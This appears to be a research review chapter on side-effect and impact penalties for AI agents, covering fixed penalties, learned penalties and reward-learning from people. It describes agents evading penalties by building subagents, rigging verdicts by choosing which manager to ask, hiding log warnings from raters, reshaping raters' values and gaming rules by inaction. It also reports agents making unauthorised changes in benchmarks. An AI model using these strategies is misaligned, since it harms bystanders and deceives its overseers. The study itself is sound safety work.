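A fixed penalty would miss some harm even if its baseline caused neither offsetting nor interference. It compares the actual world with the baseline only through the variables in its state description, so an agent loses no points for damaging anything those variables leave out. This is why the agent in the disk example could empty its colleague's files without penalty. One natural response is to describe the world in more detail, and Armstrong and Levinstein took this idea about as far as it can go.

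### Twenty billion questions

Their proposal, nicknamed "twenty billion questions", starts with an enormous list of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For any possible world w, the values of all these variables form a vector V_w. Two worlds with the same vector count as the same world. This grouping, known as coarse-graining, keeps trivial differences such as the positions of single atoms out of the penalty:

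R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X is the event that the AI is switched on, and ¬X is the event that it stays off. R is therefore the most that switching the AI on changes the probability of any combination of values.

A penalty based on probabilities does not penalize effects that the AI could not have foreseen. In the paper's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter changes sides after eating apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the two probabilities stay close.

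Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. An AI that altered its own estimating software could lower R without changing its plans, but that would be tampering with the rule rather than gaming it. The variables don't need careful definitions either, so "the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The list is meant to constrain the AI and doesn't have to describe what people care about.

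A plan to seize a large share of the world's resources would probably disturb many of these variables, and the AI would have to keep all of them looking normal at once. Thirty yes-or-no variables divide possible worlds into more than a billion groups. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore expect evasion to become much harder as the list grows, and they think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of variables.

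A longer list of variables can hide a large change, because R is the largest change in the probability of any single combination of values. Suppose the list consists of 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to come out either way when the AI is off. Every combination then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces one variable to be "yes", half of the combinations double in probability and the other half become impossible, so R is only about one in a million. With only that variable on the list, R would have been 0.5. Adding up the changes over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.5 in both cases, which suggests that a different measure of distance would solve the problem. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one possible measure and mention softer versions of it.

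Other gaps remain however one measures the distance. Designers have to leave out variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use. A sufficiently powerful AI could also take control of the world and then set every listed variable to any value. Armstrong and Levinstein say the method has to stop the AI before it gets that far.

The paper also considers measures that need no list. One measures how hard it would be, perhaps fifty years later, to tell from the state of the world whether the AI had ever been on. It would miss any harm that left no trace by then. Another compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions, but the paper concedes that an AI might produce a formally similar distribution that describes a world thoroughly rearranged to suit its goal. More generally, the paper says, the AI may think of a loophole that its designers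 cannot. More analysis lowers this risk, but the paper warns that people tend to stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

### Poison and oxygen by weight

A fixed penalty can include the right variable and still leave out what makes it matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for its rate of production and a penalty proportional to the mass of waste it releases, relative to an idle plant. Several reactions yield the product, each with different waste, but the penalty depends only on the waste's mass.

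Suppose that two of them earn a task reward of 10, and that one releases 2 tonnes of poison and the other 6 tonnes of oxygen:

| λ | Reaction releasing poison | Reaction releasing oxygen | Plant idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | −26 | 0 |

The AI never chooses the oxygen for any λ above zero. It releases the poison for λ up to 5 and shuts the plant down for any higher λ. With the vase and the omelette, a range of λ gave sensible behaviour in both cases, but no value does here because the penalty ranks the two reactions in the wrong order.

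The AI is doing what the formula rewards, which takes no ingenuity. A penalty on all deviation can also discourage welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its other work.

Weighting each kind of waste by its toxicity would solve the problem for this plant. In general, though, designers would have to specify how good or bad every kind of change is, which a penalty on change was meant to spare them. With AUP, designers can make such judgements by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they value, but Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can misspecify those goals just as they can any other reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty would then be partly learned, with the weaknesses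 of both fixed and learned penalties.

### One broken vase or a hundred

The amount of damage a penalty measures also depends on how it adds the damage up. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the Box world, where a box stands between the agent and a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer, more careful route pushes the box to the right. The agent can push it back but ends up on the far side of the box, so even this route makes the exact starting arrangement unreachable.

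The unreachability measure is at its maximum of 1 on both routes, so the agent has no reason to take the longer one. This measure scored 0 with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach than a box elsewhere. The failure therefore comes from the deviation measure, not the baseline.

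A penalty stuck at its maximum can appear to work. In the Sushi world, with the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the food alone under the unreachability penalty but took it away under the relative reachability penalty. The starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the unreachability penalty was constant and had no effect on its choices.

Relative reachability has a milder version of the same weakness. In the two-vase world described earlier, the second broken vase added only half as much to the penalty as the first. With more vases and no discounting, breaking k of them gives a total penalty of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, because each breakage halves the number of states still within reach. If λ is 10, the agent loses 5 points for the first vase and about 0.005 for the eleventh. An agent that has already broken ten vases would break another for almost any reward. AUP with one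 auxiliary goal per vase would penalize each breakage equally, but someone would have to choose the goals to match the objects.

A penalty based on a total can also miss the replacement of one thing with another. Krakovna and colleagues discuss empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might have exactly as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could be zero. Relative reachability handles this case better because it compares the two worlds state by state, and in the version that counts only decreases, newly reachable states cannot cancel out lost ones.

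### Damage far from the agent

AUP measures changes in what the agent could achieve, so it tends to miss damage that is far away. Suppose an agent sends careless instructions to a warehouse on the other side of the world, and a vase there breaks. If none of the agent's plans for its auxiliary goals would have involved that vase, the agent's attainable values stay the same and the penalty is zero.

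An auxiliary goal that required the agent to travel to the vase would hardly help. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, which makes a reward 2,000 steps away worth about 0.03% of an immediate one, so losing it barely changes the goal's value. A goal that rewarded the agent for every step the vase stayed whole, wherever the agent was, would work. But designers would have to think of the vase in advance, and much of AUP's appeal was that randomly drawn goals were enough.

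This matters a great deal if the penalty is meant to prevent ordinary damage. It matters less if the penalty is mainly meant to keep a powerful agent from taking control, because an agent that seizes resources usually changes what it can achieve.

### Work done by a second agent

Focusing on the agent's own abilities leaves a larger gap, because an agent might build another machine to act on its behalf. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explores this possibility with robots in a gridworld. A robot's goal is to reach a blue button, and its AUP penalty tracks one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button.

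Suppose the red button is worth 0.9ᵏ to a robot k steps away from it. The robot starts eight steps away, where the value is 0.43, and an inaction baseline always compares it with a robot that stayed there. The short path to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the value rises to 0.9, so the deviation is 0.47. If λ is high, the robot will take a long detour instead.

However, the robot could build a second robot from nearby parts and send it along the short route. When the second robot passes the red button, the first is still eight steps away and cannot reach the button any faster than before. The deviation is therefore zero, and the second robot goes on to press the blue button.

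This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second, which is a safety concern. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the second would obey, the first could have the red button pressed in a single step, and its attainable value would be 0.9 again.

Building the new robot could itself incur a penalty, but the first robot can avoid this by doing the work in the right order. It assembles the body without legs, hardwires a program that makes the new robot stay out of the way if the first one heads for the red button, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before.

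A stepwise baseline gives even less protection. Once the second robot exists, the first can stay idle for the rest of the episode. Its behaviour then matches the baseline at every step, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. Inaction rollouts restore some of the constraint by predicting what the second robot will do while the first stays idle, so the penalty counts predicted harm to the first robot's options when the second is built. In effect, the comparison becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the second robot is built.

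### Which penalties resist delegation

A penalty that counts losses of ability still works with the inaction baseline. Suppose the only legs available are the robot's own. If the robot gives them to an independent machine, it can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty rises. The robot can avoid the increase by building a machine that obeys it, but then it has kept the ability to get the button pressed.

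Armstrong finds that, in general, under the inaction baseline, building another agent can let the first become more powerful than the penalty was meant to allow, but not less. He therefore thinks the argument undermines AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which tries to keep many states reachable. Counting changes in both directions makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. Armstrong compares this evasion to keeping very little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card, which lets you get more whenever you like.

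AUP still constrains the second robot to some extent. If it stood on the red button, the first robot could collect the red reward by waiting, so the first robot's attainable value would rise. The penalty therefore still discourages changes to the red button, but it no longer limits the power to make those changes. Armstrong describes this as a move from attainable utility preservation to twenty billion questions. Penalizing changes to a list of world variables has the advantage of counting a change no matter which machine makes it, but it still misses changes to anything not on the list.

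Armstrong and Levinstein had already shown how two AIs can have a large effect together while neither has one alone. In their example, a laser needs two coordinates to hit an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the first coordinate and the other calculates the second, and each AI's penalty is calculated as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate would change nothing. In fact both AIs give their correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein designed this arrangement to get useful work out of low-impact AIs, but they also warned that several such AIs, deciding separately, could have a large combined impact by accident.

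### Restricting one's own future

A second machine is the clearest way to exploit a more general weakness, but an agent doesn't need one. It can lower any penalty on what it could do by restricting its own future actions, as the robot did when it disabled its ability to turn south. A penalty meant to limit what the agent is able to do then limits only its actions. The agent can benefit from this even if some penalty remains, as long as it is smaller than the penalty for doing the job directly.

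In the most extreme version, the agent is sealed in a box inside a second agent, which is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise. This arrangement gives the boxed agent the abilities that the formula requires while leaving the second agent free to act.

Readers of the post disagreed about what the loophole implies. One attributed it to AUP treating a machine the agent has built the same way as a human bystander. This commenter thought that simply removing the comparison with inaction would be worse, because the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's child breaks a vase, and expected a robust measure to need a lot of specific information about its environment. Another replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments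 and that responsibility was a distraction.

A more technical objection was that the plan might be circular, because the second robot's behaviour depends on whether the first is pursuing the red button, and the best way to pursue the button depends on what the second robot will do. The answer was that a crude program for the second robot is enough. If it gets out of the way whenever the first starts moving, heading straight for the button is always the best way to reach it. A different objection exposed a mistake in the original treatment of rollouts, which the post now corrects.

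Armstrong showed that these formulas permit the evasion, at least in small worlds he designed for the purpose. This is much weaker evidence that an agent would find the evasion. A penalty with many auxiliary goals would impose many constraints at once, and the agent would have to satisfy most of them while building something useful. Armstrong replies that a powerful agent would also have far more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid, and that he found several workable programs himself.

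### Rules for language-model agents

For language-model agents, a fixed penalty usually comes from a program that checks each action, or the state of a system afterwards, against written rules. It is easier to say exactly what such a penalty counts, and therefore what it would miss, than it is for a penalty that measures the distance between two worlds.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, train agents with a rule engine that checks each action and the state just before it. A violation, such as a destructive command, subtracts λ from that action's reward. Meeting an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it, earns a small credit. The agent also gets a separate reward for completing its task.

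The test used TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing real commands in an isolated computer environment. A small model trained only on task success averaged 3.71 violations per episode, compared with 0.66 with the penalty. Success rates were low, at 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The penalised model took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for the other model, so inactivity does not explain its lower violation count.

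Li and Shi call this harm penalty "un-gameable", which is true only in the narrow sense that an agent can't change a fixed program's output by arguing with it. The experiment counted rule violations, and an agent can reduce those without reducing harm by the same amount. The paper's examples of destructive commands are the forced deletion of a whole folder and the removal of a database. A rule that covered only those two would miss an agent that replaced every file with an empty one. An agent can also satisfy "read before you change" by opening a file and ignoring what it says. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, and they describe discovering such rules automatically as an open problem.

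The paper tests un-gameability on mathematical proofs, not harmful commands. Li and Shi compared five training signals for a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One signal only penalized erroneous steps and gave no other reward. With it, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. In another experiment, on an airline's customer-service tasks, generic rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop taking risky actions altogether. Both are clear cases of gaming, and in both a program applied the rule correctly.

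More specific rules avoided the collapse in the airline tasks. For example, they required the agent to look up a reservation before changing it, or forbade changes to basic-economy tickets. But an agent could change the wrong flight on a changeable ticket without breaking any of these rules, because rules of this sort don't specify which of the permitted changes the customer wants. Li and Shi call their penalties "verifiable" more often than "un-gameable", and "verifiable" is the better description.

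### Points lost for broken tests

The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* applies to results rather than commands. Two agents work in a shared code repository, and each can edit only its own files. A reviewer normally handles requests to change someone else's file, but the reviewer is unavailable during the experiment, so the agents often do each other the favours described earlier. Some of these favours break an absent team's services.

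The researchers told the agents in their instructions that everyone in the shared channel would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. They also gave the agents a running record of the points lost, but did not train the models on the penalty.

The penalty made favours less common and less often harmful. Over the 200 tasks in each condition, harmful favours halved from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. The drop in total favours, from 155 to 141, therefore understates the improvement. However, the experiment covered only one model, GPT-6-Luna, and it can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning that something had broken.

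The penalty helped in some cases and hurt in others. In one case, an agent without the penalty raised a page-size limit for every service, while with the penalty it added a separate limit for the service that needed one. In another, an agent without the penalty safely extended how long one service kept its logs. With the penalty, it agreed that the change was fine but didn't make it, and its colleague kept asking the absent reviewer for approval.

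The penalty measures only failed tests, so it misses any damage the tests don't cover. This could have happened in one of the successful cases, where a service needed four more units of a message-processing system that had ten units and a stated capacity of 1,200 messages per second. Adding them without changing the stated capacity would have slowed every unit. The penalised agent added the units and raised the stated capacity to 1,680, which kept the rate at 120 per unit. This was sensible if the machines could handle the extra load, but the agent had only changed a number in a file, and the paper notes that nobody demonstrated the real capacity.

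Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to fool the test. The 34 remaining harmful favours do not look like gaming either, because they failed the tests and lost points. They are unintended damage that the penalty counted but did not prevent. Gaming would show up as harm that passes the tests, and this experiment had no separate way to find such harm.

### Actions that nobody authorised

A different kind of rule lists what the agent may do and counts everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of authorised changes, and the rule is a simple subtraction:

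collateral damage = changes the agent made − changes the task authorised

The minus sign here means removing one set from another, and the authorised set includes a few routine bookkeeping changes. Eleven models attempted every task, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included at least one unauthorised change. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes that a test of task success alone would have missed. Rates across models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

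Agents did worst on ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Under its instructions, the agent should ask which one the user means. Agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, compared with a violation rate of 8.4% on other tasks.

SABench doesn't penalise the agents during the task, so its results don't show whether agents would game a penalty. The agents were trying to help and went too far. But if developers trained a model against the same rule, the model could exploit its gaps. The rule records which object the agent changed, which fields it changed and whether the change reached anyone outside the organisation. An insulting reply to the right customer would count as authorised. So would sending a permitted reply twenty times, at least as the formula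 is written, because a set contains each item only once. The rule also doesn't cover anything the agent only reads. Nor does it measure how serious a violation is, so a stray comment on an internal ticket and a confidential email to the wrong company both count simply as violations.

The rule can also err in the other direction. Three people who had not written the benchmark judged a sample of possible violations, and they agreed with the rule on 72 of the 78 cases where they reached a clear majority. They thought only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks called for a question. An agent could also avoid every violation by always asking first, so the researchers separately track unnecessary questions. In a smaller trial, requiring confirmation cut violations by 52–71% for three models but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points.

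VeriHarm-Bench, the test of coding agents published in November 2026, compares an agent with a careful and competent one, so it needs no complete list of permitted changes and can cover kinds of harm that no one listed in advance. It excludes damage that the user explicitly requested, however severe, and damage that no competent agent could have avoided while doing the task. But someone has to decide what a careful agent would have done, which is much harder to reduce to a formula than a count of missing files.

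*The Helpful Agent Problem* describes a check without these gaps. It would approve an edit outside an agent's own task only if the edit left nobody worse off, except possibly its intended beneficiary. The paper proves that such a check would prevent harm to third parties if reviewed edits and edits within an agent's own task are already safe. The researchers did not build one, and they acknowledge that a real system may not know everyone an edit affects or have tests for everything those people care about.

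## How does learning a penalty from people let the agent influence it?

People can recognise harms that a written rule leaves out, so researchers have developed several ways to learn from people which side effects matter. How much the agent can influence a learned penalty depends largely on when people supply the data and what the agent has done by then.

### Asking for permission

The most direct way to learn a penalty from people is to ask them. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows it may change some features (the free ones) and must leave others alone (the locked ones). The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

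In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes go through a closed door or require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot works out the best plan for each combination of features it might be allowed to change, and ignores any feature that none of these plans would change. It then asks the user a single question about at most k of the remaining features.

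To choose the question, the robot compares worst cases. Let u(q, c) be the value of its best plan after asking about the features in q, if c is the set of features the user would really let it change. The maximum regret of q is the most the robot could lose by not asking some better question q′:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the door route is worth 8, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 3. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. It then takes the detour when it could have had 8, for a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, for a regret of 7, so it asks about the carpet.

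The robot asks before it takes any physical action, so the user hasn't yet seen or felt any effects. However, the robot takes its task reward into account when choosing the question. This is harmless if the user answers truthfully and the answer doesn't depend on how the robot asks, because a question can then only reveal permission the user would really give.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh later considered an agent that knows of no safe plan. It asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. This agent has more to gain from a "yes", since it can't do its task without one.

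### Approval, corrections and demonstrations

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the opposite assumption, that all the agent's actions are harmless. The agent then learns a penalty only where feedback reveals harm. In the experiments, the penalty is 0 for an acceptable action, 5 for a mildly harmful one and 10 for a severely harmful one. A classifier trained on these labels then predicts the harm of actions that nobody has judged.

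When the penalty is learned from approval, the system picks random actions in selected situations and a person accepts or rejects each one. The agent can affect the answers only through what the person knows or believes about those actions. It has more opportunity to influence corrections, because the person watches it carry out its plan. If the person steps in with a different action, the system marks every action except the person's as unacceptable in that situation. If the person does nothing, the agent's action keeps its default label of harmless, so the agent benefits from anything that makes the person look away or give up on interrupting.

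When a person demonstrates a safe action, the system marks the robot's planned action as unacceptable if it differs from the one shown. The robot can't influence a demonstration recorded before it starts, but a later one depends on the situation the robot has created. If the robot has blocked the only clear path through a room, a person may have to demonstrate walking over the carpet, and the system will learn that this is acceptable.

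The person can also rank two actions by safety. If both are unsafe, the method has the person choose one at random, and the system still marks that one as acceptable. The system limits this problem by drawing the pairs at random, but an agent that could choose the pairs could get a harmful action accepted by offering it next to another harmful one. The method can also use a person's gaze, treating an action as acceptable if its outcome matches where the person is looking on average. An agent could affect that label just by attracting the person's attention.

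The paper's model excludes these weaknesses by assuming that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate. Most of the experiments used simulated people, whom the agent could not mislead. In those experiments, corrections taught the agent to avoid side effects with relatively little feedback, but they require someone to supervise the robot constantly.

### Learning from how people left a room

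A robot may be able to learn what people care about without asking them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a fragile vase still stands in the middle of a room that Alice has been walking through, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

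Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice. Let θ be the weights she gives to features such as broken vases, and s₀ the state in which the robot finds the room. The algorithm adds up the probability of every past that could have led to s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

The agent chooses the reward parameters θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely, allowing for prior expectations about θ, and combines the inferred reward with the task reward. Suppose Alice is equally likely to care about the vase or not. The vase is certain to be intact if she cares and has a 20% chance of being intact if she doesn't. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

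Shah and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties in small gridworlds. In one, a toy train runs round a track. When penalized for any difference from the starting state, the robot immediately broke the train so that it stayed in place. With the learned reward, the robot let the train run. In another world, Alice had already used one battery to keep the train going, and the robot inferred that it should supply the next one. The relative reachability penalty counted using up a battery as a side effect, so under that penalty the robot let the train stop unless the task reward included keeping it running.

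The method failed when a vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer that she did, and broke it. Both fixed penalties kept the robot from breaking it. The robot also avoided the vase when the algorithm did not assume a known starting point for Alice, because some of the routes the algorithm then considered went past the vase.

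The algorithm needs an accurate model of how the world works so that it can separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Shah and colleagues also chose the features by hand. The algorithm can't detect preferences that nobody had to act on. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there.

### Data from before and after the agent acts

Alice finished arranging the room before the robot started, so nothing the robot does can change the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent whose goal is to maximise whatever reward someone described in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what the description says, but if the goal is to maximise whatever reward the envelope will describe in an hour, the agent can write the description itself.

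An agent can influence the ratings and corrections it receives while it works, because its earlier actions affect what people see, what they come to expect and how much effort it takes them to object.

Data collected before the agent acts stay out of its reach only if the system keeps using them instead of newer data. A robot that repeated Shah and colleagues' inference after a year of tidying Alice's room would treat its own choices as if they were Alice's. Data that predate one agent may also reflect the influence of an earlier one. Early data also can't include people's reactions to harms they would recognise only when they saw them, which is a strong reason to keep asking people.

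Data collected later isn't necessarily corrupt either. If a user has a settled opinion about the carpet and will state it truthfully whenever the robot asks, the robot gains nothing from choosing when to ask. Whether the data is corrupt depends on whether the agent is learning the user's opinion or helping to form it.

### Choosing who gives the verdict

Armstrong and colleagues make this distinction precise for agents that learn a reward function while also trying to maximise it. Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the rule that says how likely each reward function R is to be the right one after that history. Let μ be the environment, which determines how the world responds to each action, including what each person would answer. The learning process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ) such that:

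P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In other words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows:

Σ over h of P(h | π) Σ over R of P(R | h) R does not depend on π

This condition must hold from every point in the history, not just the start. If it fails, the process is riggable, and the agent can push the expected verdict in a direction it prefers.

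In the shared disk example, destroying the colleague's folder earns 10 and compressing the agent's own logs earns 8. The agent must now ask one of two managers whether destroying the folder would be harmful. The penalty for destroying it will be 20 if the manager says yes and 0 if the manager says no. The agent knows that manager A will say no and manager B will say yes.

- If it asks A and destroys the folder, it scores 10 − 0 = 10.
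- If it asks B and compresses the logs, it scores 8.

The agent asks manager A. It hasn't lied or changed anyone's mind, but its choice of manager has determined how its later action will be judged.

If the agent loses 1 point for asking A, it still prefers A, by 9 to 8. But asking A and destroying the folder is now worth less than asking B and destroying it, whichever verdict is right. The values are 9 against 10 with no penalty, and −11 against −10 with the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. In their example, a child can ask one parent for career advice, and the mother will recommend banking (worth 10) while the father will recommend medicine (worth 1). Even if the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, the child prefers to ask her, by 9 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in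 this way, and that for any riggable process one can relabel the reward functions so that the agent does.

What the managers would say determines which kind of process this is:

| Managers' answers | Expected penalty after asking A | Expected penalty after asking B | Learning process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sees no harm, B objects | 0 | 20 | Riggable |
| Each objects with probability 50%, independently | 10 | 10 | Unriggable but influenceable |
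| Both object or neither does, with equal probability | 10 | 10 | Uninfluenceable |

In the last case, both managers might be reporting the same company rule, which the agent can learn from either of them. If their answers are independent, the agent can't shift the average, but when the managers disagree, its choice of whom to ask still determines the penalty. An agent might ask whoever is nearer. In a gridworld version of the career example, the agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected a value of 5.2. If the mother's answer was the correct one, the actual value of its behaviour was 2.45.

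Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, though, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best policy. For the independent managers, the counterpart sets the penalty at −10 if neither would object, 10 if they would disagree and 30 if both would object. After the agent hears that A sees no harm, the penalty is equally likely to be −10 or 10, so it still averages 0. But a penalty of −10 rewards the agent for destroying the folder, so this equivalence doesn't make the verdicts sensible.

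Unriggable processes also allow some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and it will be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because white is still the rewarded colour half the time. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

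An agent may also influence what it learns by avoiding a question. In another of the gridworld experiments, the agent knew that both parents would recommend medicine, but the learning rule gave each career a probability of one half as long as it asked neither. The agent therefore went straight for the banker's money. This behaviour had a nominal value of 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the reward function the agent would have learned by asking. Similarly, an agent with a learned side-effect penalty could avoid asking about a harmful shortcut if the penalty is lower when it doesn't ask than after an honest answer. Zhang and colleagues remove that advantage by treating every unknown feature as locked.

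These results assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and judges its whole history by the reward function it has learned by the end. They show when an agent has an incentive to influence what it learns, but not whether it will do so. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for side-effect penalties, because one of the main reasons to learn a penalty from people is that they can correct mistakes later.

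### Raters who see only part of what happened

An agent can gain by controlling what a rater sees, even when there is only one rater and that rater's values never change. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of results, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to score well under that model.

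In Lang and colleagues' model, the true value of a sequence of events s is G(s), but the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the expected value:

Ĝ(o) = Σ over s of B(s | o) G(s)

The larger Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′) is, the more likely the rater is to prefer o to o′. Training wrongly treats the rater as having seen everything, so the system learns how good each sequence looks to the rater rather than how good it is.

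Suppose the rater of the disk agent sees only a log. Destroying the folder normally produces a warning in the log, but the agent can suppress it and leave the log blank. Compression also leaves a blank log, unless the agent prints a line for every file, which wastes time worth 3. The task reward is automatic, and the rater judges only the harm, which is 20 if the folder is gone. On seeing a blank log, a trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the folder is gone and a suspicious rater thinks there is a 60% chance, so they assign penalties of 2 and 12:

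| Action | True value | Score from trusting rater | Score from suspicious rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compress, blank log | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Compress, long log | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroy, visible warning | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Destroy, suppressed warning | −10 | 8 | −2 |

The agent destroys the folder and hides the warning when the rater is trusting, but switches at a suspicion of 25% to compressing its logs and printing a long record that nobody needs. Quiet compression is actually the best action, but it doesn't score highest at any level of suspicion, because hidden destruction leaves the same blank log and earns 2 more for the space it frees.

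Lang and colleagues define both failures by the size of the rater's errors. A sequence's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true value. The long log is an example of overjustification because it corrects the rater's suspicion but lowers the true value overall.

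They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one that looks worse to the rater. The favoured policy looks better but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the same difference for the optimal policy. This difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. It can be larger only if the overestimation error is higher, which gives deceptive inflation, or the underestimation error is lower, which gives overjustification.

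The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the system has unlimited comparisons from raters who choose in the way the model describes. It also assumes that raters don't know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would judge the agent correctly on average, even without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues leave out direct false statements by the agent, such as saying that an investment is growing when it is shrinking. Their result shows that selective evidence is enough to cause trouble without them.

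Knowing the rater's beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without that command. A learning system can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices, and it could fit the feedback perfectly while wrongly assigning a high value to hiding errors.

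### Whose judgement counts after the agent has changed it

With the hidden warning, there is still a clear standard, because a rater who saw the disk would object. That standard is lost if the agent changes what the rater values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents the rater's preferences, beliefs and emotions by a variable θ, which the agent's actions can change. The same event can then have different values under the reward functions R_θ and R_θ′.

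In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates each showing at −100, but after seeing some he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. Over three steps, a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him conspiracy theories every time, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

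If turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is a side effect, his earlier judgement implies a large penalty for it and his later judgement implies a bonus. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every set of values the person could come to have. We can't tell from the numbers alone which judgement is right, because a therapy that a patient hates at first and later values could have exactly the same numbers, and many people would then side with the later judgement.

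The choice of judgement determines what the agent has reason to do:

- If each moment counts as the person rates it at the time, a long enough future can repay the initial cost of changing the person. Carroll and colleagues see this pattern in recommender systems that learn from clicks.
- If only the final judgement counts, objections made before the change have no weight at all. Standard RLHF resembles this case, because people judge a response after they have read it.
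- If only the initial judgement counts, the agent has no reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if he already was one when the system learned his values, it will try to keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind.

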